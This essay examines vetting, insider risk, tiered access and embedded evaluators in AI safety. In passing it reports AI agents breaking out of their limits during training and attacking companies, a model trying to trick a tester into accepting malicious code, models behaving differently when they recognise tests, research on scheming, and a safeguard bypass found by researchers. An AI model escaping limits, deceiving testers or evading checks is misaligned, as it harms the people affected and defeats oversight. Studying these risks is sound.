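Another objection is that these tests would unfairly penalize people for traits they can't change and may never act on. A government could also brand its opponents as psychopaths. Althaus and Baumann take both concerns seriously but point out that employers already select for partly innate traits, such as intelligence. They also compare their tests to the investigation for a top-secret clearance, which people tolerate when the stakes are high but wouldn't accept for a routine job. This defense is reasonable for someone who will control a very powerful AI system, but weak for an applicant to a twelve-week fellowship.

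Even a perfect test for dark traits would predict future harm poorly. Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with only a slightly higher risk of insider wrongdoing. Suppose that 2% of the 10,000 applicants, or 200 people, have a trait that doubles their risk of causing harm. Rejecting all 200 would keep out, on average, about 0.4 of the 10 dangerous applicants, or 4%. If the trait raised the risk tenfold, rejecting them would keep out about 1.7.

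The 2% in this example is close to the estimate for psychopathy in the general population in *What is malevolence?*, which treats that estimate as a minimum. But the traits vary by degree, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. In one survey of more than 37,000 people, over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. Presumably most of them will never act on it.

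People who sincerely want to do good can still have dark traits. *What is malevolence?* says that some of its authors became interested in these traits after meeting highly narcissistic and manipulative people in effective altruism. They suspect that the movement appeals to narcissists who want to see themselves as exceptionally caring, though they think most of its members have lower levels of dark traits than the average person. Even an accurate test for dark traits would miss a kind and honest researcher who leaks a dangerous design because she thinks the public needs to know.

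### People who change after joining

A check before hiring can only find what is there at the time. Martin and Mercer write that most known insiders became a threat after they joined, and that people who join with hostile plans are less common. (Skilled infiltrators may also be less likely to get caught, so the known cases could understate their number.)

If 7 of 10 dangerous applicants form their harmful intentions only after they apply, a check that detects 80% of people who already have such intentions will catch 2.4 of the 10 on average, or 24%. It might catch slightly more if it also looked for warning signs, such as the psychiatric history that Bruce Ivins left off his medical forms. But many people with a difficult history never harm anyone, so looking for such signs would produce more false positives.

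For this reason, Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into three parts. Pre-trust measures are the checks before someone gets access. In-trust measures continue afterwards, and include monitoring, support for staff and confidential ways to report a worry about a colleague. Both depend on foundations, such as good management and a culture in which people take security seriously. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a shorter article also by Martin and Mercer, explains that all three are needed because insider risk arises from a whole organization and not just from individuals.

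One option is to repeat the original check, as the FBI does every three years in biodefense. If people are equally likely to become a threat at any point in that period, an average of 18 months will pass before their next check, which may miss them. Continuous monitoring can shorten the delay between checks.

Monitoring also has a base-rate problem. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees uses software that looks for unusual behavior, such as large downloads at night, and the software raises a false alarm about each employee on an average of 1 in every 1,000 working days. With 250 working days a year, the company will get about 250 false alarms a year, or one per working day, while it may go years without a real case. If the false-alarm rate were 1 in 100, there would be ten per working day, and the security staff might start ignoring them.

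But a false alarm about an employee usually does less harm than wrongly rejecting an applicant. A security officer can look at the logs, ask the employee what happened and find that she was backing up an experiment. She keeps her job, and the check takes an hour. This works only if the company treats the alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of wrongdoing. If people think an innocent mistake could get them fired, as Jasmine Wang says happened to her at OpenAI, they may stop reporting their own mistakes.

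The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) found that organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident and contained only 13% within 30 days. Someone who copied a model's weights could share them many times in 67 days. The Institute estimates that software for analyzing user behavior saves an organization $5.1 million. DTEX, which sponsored the study, sells software for managing insider risk, so the estimate needs independent confirmation.

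Colleagues can notice things that software can't, such as despair, a new grievance or a sudden change in beliefs, but they don't always report them. The FBI arrested William Millay, an American soldier, after he left secret documents for an undercover agent he took to be a Russian officer. According to SecurityWeek, nobody had reported him. People may be more willing to speak up if their reports usually lead to help for the colleague, and to an investigation only when there is a specific reason for one. The reports also need to reach someone who can act on them, which the early warning signs about OpenAI's agents did not.

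### How often do insiders mean to do harm?

Most insider incidents at ordinary companies result from accidents or carelessness. The Ponemon Institute studied 7,490 incidents at 354 organizations and attributed 53% to negligent employees, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to outsiders who had stolen login details. Among the incidents caused by insiders, about two-thirds were negligent and one-third malicious. Negligence here includes ignoring security warnings and pressing the wrong button (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*).

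Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, also shows more breaches from errors than from misuse. Miscellaneous errors accounted for 8% of breaches and privilege misuse, in which people abuse access they legitimately have, for 3%. The figures were 12% and 7% in the 2025 edition, and 25% and 8% in the 2024 edition. The share of breaches from outside hacking rose, so the falling percentages don't necessarily mean that insiders have become more careful or honest.

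Both sources probably undercount malicious incidents, since malicious insiders try to hide what they did. It's also unclear whether malicious incidents do more damage than negligent ones. In the Ponemon study, a malicious incident cost about $742,000 on average and a negligent one about $747,000. But Carrier Management cites an IBM estimate of $4.92 million per malicious insider incident, more than six times as much. IBM's estimate comes from a study of data breaches, while Ponemon counts a wider range of incidents. These averages are of little use for estimating the harm from a catastrophe, which would be far outside the range of ordinary business losses.

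These figures allow a rough estimate of how many insider incidents a trust check before hiring could prevent. Of 100 incidents, about 34 would be malicious. If 3 in 10 of those involved someone who already meant harm when they joined, that makes about 10 incidents, and a check that caught 80% of such people would prevent about 8. Preventing those 8 might be well worth it if they included the worst cases, but an organization that relied on vetting alone would still have the other 92.

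To prevent unintended harm, an employer has to assess more than a candidate's intentions. Martin and Mercer divide trustworthiness into good intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Judgment deserves separate attention in AI safety because an honest, skilled and reliable person can still wrongly decide to publish something dangerous. Checking whether staff were trustworthy would not have fixed the open internet connections that let AI models attack real companies in 2026.

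Training programs look for research ability, but running a dangerous evaluation safely is a different skill, which an employer could test directly. The employer could give a candidate a practice environment that is supposed to be offline but isn't, and see whether she checks the connection before starting. It could also assess her judgment by describing a dual-use discovery and asking what she would do next, whom she would consult and what would change her mind.

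Tests of judgment have three advantages over trying to detect bad intentions. Well-meaning people have less reason to disguise how they think, although they may still guess what the interviewer wants to hear. Poor judgment is also much more common than malice. If 1 in 10 applicants had seriously poor judgment, and the test were as accurate as the check in the opening example, 64% of the people who failed would actually have poor judgment. Nobody has shown that a test of judgment can be that accurate. But a mistaken result would do less damage, because the program could train the people who failed instead of rejecting them.

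## What is lost when capable people are kept out?

A program that rejected everyone flagged by the check in the earlier example would turn away about 62 harmless people for each dangerous one. How much is lost depends on who replaces them. MATS had 2,203 applicants for 126 offers in summer 2026, so someone nearly as good would usually take a rejected applicant's place, and the loss would be the difference between the two people's work. But if a project needs an expert on how viruses evolve and the only suitable applicant fails the check, the project loses all the work she would have done.

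Recruiters call a strong candidate they wrongly reject a false negative, because their test failed to detect her ability. (In vetting, the term means a dangerous person who gets through.) AI safety programs do little vetting, so when they wrongly reject strong candidates, it is probably mostly because they misjudge ability.

### How many strong applicants get refused?

Application materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of MATS fellows, a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.6. Suppose this correlation held for all 2,203 applicants, both measures followed a bell curve, and MATS made its 126 offers using those materials alone. Then about 15% to 31% of the 126 applicants who would have done best would get an offer. The true share is probably higher, because fellows who passed selection resemble each other, which makes the correlation weaker among them than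 among all applicants. But even with a correlation of 0.8, about half of the best 126 would not get an offer.

Some capable people who are rejected will get into another program or apply again. Others will give up, and the program that rejected them will rarely find out what they could have done, though it does find out when a fellow it admitted turns out badly. Programs therefore get more evidence for raising the bar than for lowering it. They could correct this by following up with rejected applicants, or by giving a few places to borderline applicants by lottery and comparing how they do.

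The simplest argument for admitting more people is that more useful work would get done, provided the field has enough of everything else the work requires, such as mentors and computing power. If funders are as short of grantmakers as Coefficient Giving says, one extra grantmaker might achieve more than many extra researchers waiting for a grant.

The field's history offers some support for admitting people without conventional credentials. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics considered the subject "very fringe" until quite recently. A program that required conventional credentials would have rejected Yudkowsky. But we remember him because his ideas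 spread, and nobody has counted the self-taught writers whose ideas led nowhere.

### Do people with different training find different errors?

Suppose a body of research contains 100 errors, and 20 of them are in a blind spot that everyone trained in the field shares. Each insider who reviews it has a 60% chance of spotting each of the other 80 errors and no chance of spotting those 20. Three insiders will together find about 75 errors, and a fourth would find about 3 more. If the fourth reviewer were instead an outsider with no blind spot but only a 30% chance of spotting each error, they would find 7 or 8 more.

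The outsider adds more than twice as much, despite being half as good at finding ordinary errors. If the blind spot contained only 5 errors, the fourth insider would be slightly more useful. The case for varied training therefore depends on how much a field's members all overlook, which is hard for them to judge.

One possible blind spot in AI safety concerns scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming with attempts to teach apes language about 50 years ago. The paper warns that AI safety researchers, like the ape researchers, may see what they expect to see, especially since most papers that claim to find rogue behavior come from a small group of overlapping authors. It treats scheming as a serious risk and calls for more rigorous experiments. The 2026 break-ins have since shown that models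 can do serious harm against their developers' wishes, but they don't prove that every laboratory result was sound.

Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, a popular branch of interpretability research, often reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic conferences. If so, more contact with outsiders would save effort as well as catch errors.

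More recently, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release in June 2026. Anthropic, government testers and private firms had already spent thousands of hours trying to do the same. Anthropic considers the bypass minor, but it trained a new filter to block it. This shows the value of extra reviewers, though not necessarily of different training, since Amazon's researchers may well have had the same training as the earlier testers.

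### Will outsiders say what insiders won't?

Employees of AI companies have reason to be careful about what they say. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything that might look bad, and that claims about AI's dangers had to meet a much higher standard than claims about its benefits. Researchers who expected trouble getting a paper approved might never start the project. The firing of three OpenAI safety researchers, whatever the reason for it, probably made others more cautious.

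People outside AI companies are freer to speak but often know less. Most people in AI safety would say outsiders were wrong to dismiss alignment as fringe. A useful critic needs both independence and enough information to know what to criticize. Evaluators at nonprofits come closest to having both, as long as companies let them see what they need.

Some insiders do speak out. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its work in that area. Transformer's article criticizes the influence of Coefficient Giving, which provides most of Transformer's funding. Funding evidently doesn't prevent all criticism, though we can't tell how much it does prevent.

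### Who could capture the field?

A larger field should be harder for one company, funder or ideology to control, but only if the newcomers have their own sources of money and ideas. If AI safety doubles in size and Coefficient Giving still pays for most of it, Coefficient's influence grows too. A professor with a permanent post adds more independence than ten fellows who all hope for grants from the same funder.

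The people who check AI companies have close ties to those companies and to the main funder, Coefficient Giving. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient and 80,000 Hours. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He is now head of safety at CAISI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources said people generally handle these conflicts in good faith. The ties exist partly because for years few people worked on AI safety, and they now fill many of the senior posts.

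Shared ideas can have a similar effect even without money. People in an introductory course may adopt its conclusions because the readings and the discussion leader agree, without hearing a strong objection. A thousand graduates of such a course would make the field bigger without making it harder for a single ideology to dominate. Course organizers could reduce this problem by teaching the best objections and asking participants to argue against the readings.

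### Hiring people you know

Hiring through personal contacts is quick, and it uses information that an application can't provide. Alex Altair, who runs a small research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that when a stranger applies, he thinks, "Well, now I have to vet you."

But several recommendations from one social circle may provide no more evidence than one. Suppose three people vouch for a candidate, and each has a 10% chance of being badly wrong about her. If they judged her independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. If two of them formed their opinion by listening to the third, it is 1 in 10, even though the employer hears the same three recommendations.

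Friends also tend to share blind spots, so a team hired this way can be unusually trustworthy but also more likely than most to make the same mistake. Some of the field's institutions make these shared blind spots worse. To join the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, a person must win significant trust from existing members, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough. In 2023 Krueger listed "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me" among the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at mainstream machine learning conferences.

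A small group of friends can respond to a new model within days, which is a real defense of working that way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that this is a very long time in the field. Academic reviewers are also unpaid and under pressure, and some hand the work to a chatbot. An organization could still work quickly on early drafts, then pay someone from another field to look for errors before it relies on a result.

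### Was effective altruism "vetting-constrained"?

In 2019 some effective altruists called their movement "vetting-constrained". They argued that it had billions of dollars and many capable people who couldn't find work in it, but funded few new organizations because it lacked people to evaluate them. Grantmakers who had no time to investigate a stranger's project relied on references and prestige, or funded an established group instead. One start-up reportedly approached four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision.

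A manager at one fund disagreed, at least about projects meant to build up the movement itself. That fund had received fewer applications than it expected and had time to investigate more. It approved about a quarter of the applications, and about half were clearly too weak. The manager thought good projects and mentoring were scarcer than vetting, and said a year later that they still were.

Another reply was that whether vetting is in short supply depends on the funder's standard. A funder that will accept almost anything needs no vetting, and if its standard is impossibly high, no amount of vetting will find a project that meets it. A funder with a backlog of applications could therefore hire more investigators or lower its standard. People who favored a lower standard thought the movement worried too much about its reputation, while those who favored a high one feared that weak organizations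 would do damage.

The critics also wanted funders to stop deferring to each other. Suppose each of four funders has a 60% chance of approving a good project and a 20% chance of approving a harmful one. If three of them follow the fourth, the overall chances of funding stay the same. If all four decide independently, the chance that at least one funds the project rises to 97% for a good project and 59% for a harmful one. The rise for harmful projects is the unilateralist's curse again. Given 20 good projects and one harmful one, funders deciding independently would fund, on average, about 7.5 more good projects and 0.4 more harmful ones. That would be worthwhile unless a harmful project did more than about 19 times as much harm as a good one did good.

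A reading group or a study of AI policy probably meets that condition, but a company that plans to build powerful models may not. By 2026 the field had much more money, and Coefficient Giving was again saying it lacked grantmakers. More money makes it easier to give small grants to several unfamiliar projects and see what they achieve. This reduces the need to judge projects in advance, but it doesn't make a dangerous project safer to try.

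### The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff

A sudden US restriction in 2026 excluded people regardless of their ability or record. On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to its two newest models: Fable 5, the public version, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations. In the letter, he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

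Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company cut off its foreign staff and, because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, switched both models off for all customers. NDTV, citing The New York Times, reports that executives had less than 90 minutes' notice and that many employees still didn't know the reason nearly a week later.

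The government had learned of the bypass that Amazon's researchers found. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's response to concerns about Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

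The dispute was therefore about safeguards that any user, American or foreign, might get around. Nationality came into it because Lutnick used export rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented to apply such controls to an AI model and to every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

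On June 26 a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. They could therefore use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, before they could use Fable 5, the model made for the public. That order is hard to explain as a way of limiting risk. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, even for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He said publicly that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reports. Customers got Fable back on July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

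A longer or broader order would have done far more damage. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that applying the rule to every leading company would make developing advanced AI unprofitable and perhaps illegal, because so many of its developers are foreign. Research cited by Just Security found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Companies don't publish their own figures, but their safety teams recruit from the same pool.

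The government gave up these controls but kept the power it had claimed. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, defended their use in October. National limits have also affected testers. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1.

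### Should nationality count?

One serious argument for nationality limits is that a government can pressure its citizens abroad, for example by threatening their families, and even an honest person with a spotless record may give in. In June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked the administration to restrict access to US national laboratories for Chinese nationals, who had visited them more than 5,000 times in a year. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the senators cited China's National Intelligence Law as a risk. Their letter concerned government laboratories, not AI companies.

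Humans First, a group that wants more democratic control of AI, has applied a similar argument to the companies. Its chair, Amy Kremer, points out in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a spy can learn a lot from a company's plans and partners without stealing a model. The article mentions the Alfozan and Ding cases, though neither has produced a lasting finding of espionage.

Even if foreigners are riskier on average, banning them would be a very inaccurate check. Suppose 1 in 10,000 American employees and 3 in 10,000 foreign employees would misuse their access. A ban would exclude about 3,300 harmless people for each dangerous one. The hypothetical check in the previous section would exclude about 625 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

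A ban could also help the countries it is meant to guard against. Researchers who studied as undergraduates in China made up 38% of those publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024, by one count that Just Security cites, and 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, a commentary, warns that driving them out could waste America's lead. Someone who loses a job in California may take their skills to a Chinese competitor, where no American company can supervise their work.

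### Checks based on individual risk

A week before the letter to Anthropic, the president took a gentler approach and offered AI companies help with personnel vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to set up partnerships with willing companies. The deadline passed in early October, and no agency appears to have announced any vetting help.

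Just Security proposes using such help to check individuals according to the damage their access could do:

| What the employee can do | Suggested check |
|---|---|
| Most ordinary work | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Query unreleased models, or run tests for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | A review of regular travel to countries of concern, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties |
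| Move model weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, an investigation like the one for a security clearance, and continuing checks |

The proposal is based on the plans defense contractors have long written for who may see controlled technology. AI companies would also need to log employees' prompts and the model's responses, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

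California requires an employer that buys an investigative report on an applicant to get the applicant's written permission and offer them a copy, which can alert a suspected spy. Under the proposal, a government agency could solve this problem by keeping the sensitive details and sending the company only a recommendation. That would protect intelligence sources, but it would also make errors hard to correct. An engineer whom the agency has confused with someone else might lose access without learning why.

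The proposal is much better than a ban, though the evidence for its checks is no stronger than the evidence for security clearances, which have missed some spies. Companies should also apply the same scale to Americans, since an employee who can copy the weights is dangerous whatever their nationality. The proposal would still exclude some people because of where they come from. The US normally denies licenses to share certain weapons-related information with Chinese nationals, so Just Security expects companies would have to keep them out of tests designed to draw such information from a model. A Chinese biologist might therefore be allowed to make a model more capable but not to do the safety work of checking whether it could help someone build a weapon.

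### The case for growing slowly

Keeping people out can also make it easier to train those who are let in. Newcomers learn when to ask for advice, what not to publish and how to admit a mistake largely by watching experienced colleagues, and fast growth leaves fewer of them for each newcomer to watch. If a field grows by 25% a year and nobody leaves, a fifth of its members joined within the past year. If it doubles every year, half joined within the past year and three-quarters have less than two years' experience. With so many fellows in training, the AI safety field could nearly double in a year.

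The danger is greatest where a single careless person can undo everyone else's caution. In the earlier example, one newcomer raised the chance of a harmful publication from 9% to 21%. Growth can also weaken integrity if people see colleagues get ahead by exaggerating results or hiding mistakes. DeepMind and OpenAI tightened control over what their researchers could publish as they became commercial businesses. They were also growing, but the pressure to sell products explains the tighter control better than the arrival of unsuitable people does.

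Some people should be refused outright. Lying about one's identity or inventing research is a good reason to reject even a talented applicant. So are independent accusations of deceit from several former colleagues, such as those made against Sam Bankman-Fried. Someone who repeatedly ignores safety rules and won't accept correction shouldn't test dangerous models, even if his motives are excellent. These reasons all concern what the person has done, which gives much better grounds for refusal than an unusual background or a lack of friends in the field.

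A program can limit its growth and still recruit widely. MATS could keep its intake at 126 and give a few of those places to people from unfamiliar disciplines whom no mentor has met. Each would need an experienced colleague with time to explain how the field works and to listen when the newcomer thinks the field is making a mistake.

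## Can limits on access do what vetting cannot?

Suppose 200 people at an AI company can copy its model weights, but only 20 of them need to. If the company removes that ability from the other 180, and the 20 are no more likely to steal the weights than their colleagues, the chance that an insider steals them falls by about 90%. The hypothetical check from earlier, which catches 80% of people who already mean harm when they apply, would cut the risk by only about 24% if seven in ten thieves decide to steal after they join.

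Limits on access work better than vetting here because nobody has to identify the thieves. They also let the field stay open to newcomers. Anyone could take a course or do a fellowship using public models, and would be checked later, when they needed access to something dangerous.

The same check would wrongly flag about 115 of the 2,300 fellows expected in 2026. If 100 of the fellows went on to jobs with dangerous access and only those 100 had to take the check, it would wrongly flag about 5, who could still do other work in the field. Investigators with 2,300 hours could also spend 23 hours on each of the 100 instead of one hour on every fellow. And if people who want to do harm seek out the sensitive jobs, they will make up a larger share of the 100 than of all fellows, so a flag will be more likely to be correct.

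Tiered access, which limits what people can reach according to their role and the checks they have passed, protects only what a company can restrict. It wouldn't stop someone from posting a dangerous idea they worked out from public papers. Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly needed little more than a building badge to record OpenAI's meetings. People also tend to keep permissions after they stop needing them. Jasmine Wang says she asked OpenAI to remove her access to an executive's inbox and still had it later. Access that expires by default would help, though renewing it would be tedious.

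### How much access does the work need?

A company or institute could match access to work roughly like this:

| Work | Least access it needs | What that access doesn't allow |
|---|---|---|
| Courses, policy work and most first research projects | Public models, and open models whose weights are online | Studying a company's model before release |
| Looking for bias or for ways around a public model's safeguards | A research account that the company won't close when a test breaks its usual rules | Seeing why the model behaved as it did |
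| Testing whether a new model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Supervised use of the unreleased model with its filters off | Seeing how the company itself uses the model |
| Finding out whether training has taught a model to deceive its developer | Earlier versions of the model, its training records, its internal workings and the staff who trained it | Repeating the work outside the company |
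| Running the computers that store the weights | The ability to copy the weights | Very little, but few safety researchers need it |

The danger increases most when someone who can use a model's weights can also copy them. A researcher studying a model's internals can send experiments to the company's computers and get the results back without receiving a copy of the weights.

Companies already tier access, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5 only to selected organizations. This makes sense for cybersecurity, because defenders have to look for the same flaws as attackers. Tiered access does little to prevent accidents, though. The British government's testers at AISI were about as trustworthy as users get, and Mythos 5 still tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code. A limited release may only postpone misuse if the company later gives everyone the same abilities.

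Too little access can make safety research worse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why outsiders who test only the finished model miss important risks:

- A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do serious damage in that time.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
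- A model may recognize that it is in a test and behave differently.

Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this argument. But the Hugging Face attack supports the first two reasons well, since the agents began breaking out of their limits during training in May.

Limiting researchers' time also limits their access. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Researchers therefore need at least enough access to reach a reliable answer. A tester with less may produce a reassuring report about the wrong thing.

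### What did experts think of vetted researcher access?

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed specialists about 27 ways to reduce large-scale harm from AI. They invited 303 people in August 2024, and 76 completed the survey. The specialists worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They rated how well each measure would reduce each of four kinds of harm, and could explain their answers. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

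One of the measures was vetted researcher access. The survey described it as special accounts for "good faith" researchers who test models in the public interest, with protection from bans and legal trouble when a test breaks the usual terms. A separate measure covered deeper access, such as inspecting a model's internal workings.

Many of the experts who commented thought vetted access would reduce risk. They expected independent researchers to find threats companies had missed, and some thought it would let minority groups test models for bias without paying much. Others doubted it would help with biosecurity, or thought researchers who could only send questions to a model would learn too little. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

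The support was moderate, though. Vetted researcher access ranked higher when experts rated it by itself than when they had to choose ten measures, and it isn't among the eight that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities. The three measures that did best overall were outside audits before release, risk assessments before release, and incident reporting. Uuk and colleagues warn that some of the differences between the two rankings may reflect inconsistent answers to a long survey.

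The survey provides little evidence about whether vetted researchers would misuse their access. The experts judged whether the measure would reduce harm from AI models, and they were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator was in charge. Those assumptions remove most of the difficulty of vetting. About 80% of respondents worked at universities or nonprofits, as do many of the people who would benefit from such access. Only 8% came from industry, compared with 17% of those invited.

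Several experts asked how anyone would decide who counts as a good-faith researcher. Good faith depends on intentions, which a company can't see. A biologist who asks a model how to make a virus more contagious may be testing its safeguards or planning an attack, and her questions could look the same either way. A company could accept only people with posts at universities or government laboratories, but this would exclude self-taught researchers and would have let Bruce Ivins through. It could also trust its own impression of each applicant, but it may too readily see bad faith in its critics.

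Rules about conduct would work better. A researcher could agree to test only certain topics, report flaws to the company before publishing them, and stay away from other people's data. She would lose her access if she broke the rules, whatever her motives. Such rules seem about right for a public model, which a dishonest researcher could use under another name anyway. They are too weak a safeguard for an unreleased model with its filters off, because a skilled liar could follow them for a while before breaking them.

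### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator gets much deeper access than a researcher with a special account, but the company watches the work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this arrangement lets outsiders study internal systems and practices under stronger security controls. It recommends that companies start these assessments now, looking first at how well they monitor and restrict their own AI agents and whether their models are aligned. It also recommends that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent problems.

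In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company. Six days later, on September 18, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will test models and their safeguards and assess their alignment.
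- Evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch training, follow decisions about releases and talk directly to staff.
- Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and that Accenture would do similar work for other AI developers.

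On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, and they don't want AI companies to own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

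The objection has force even if everyone at Faculty is honest. Suppose an evaluation contract earns a firm $50 million a year and its other business with the same company earns $200 million. A harsh report could put $250 million at risk, so the firm's managers have a strong reason to prefer mild wording, whatever the contract says about independence. These figures are invented, and the companies haven't said how much Accenture will earn from either kind of work. However, embedded evaluation needs a lot of staff quickly, and few organizations without ties to the industry have enough people.

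Ties other than money can also affect an evaluator's independence. METR, which discussed a similar role at Anthropic using its own funding, says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, it worked unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The best protection may be to have several evaluators with different expertise who say publicly where they disagree, which the letter also asks for.

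### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company would match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16, after its October pilot with METR and Redwood, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's own researchers, including source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs.

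| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff they can talk to |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring planned | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
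| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls all four good choices and is glad the work is happening at all, but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He cites one report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

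NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

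Some caution about access is reasonable, because an embedded evaluator is one more insider. If Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, gave typical staff access to 50 evaluators as trustworthy as its staff, its insider risk would rise by about 1%. If only 500 employees had access as deep as the evaluators', the risk from that kind of access would rise by 10%. The evaluators might easily make up for this by finding one serious gap in the company's monitoring. They would also be easier to supervise than staff scattered across many projects. OpenAI plans to have its assessors work in a secure environment on its premises.

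### Can a company use security to keep critics out?

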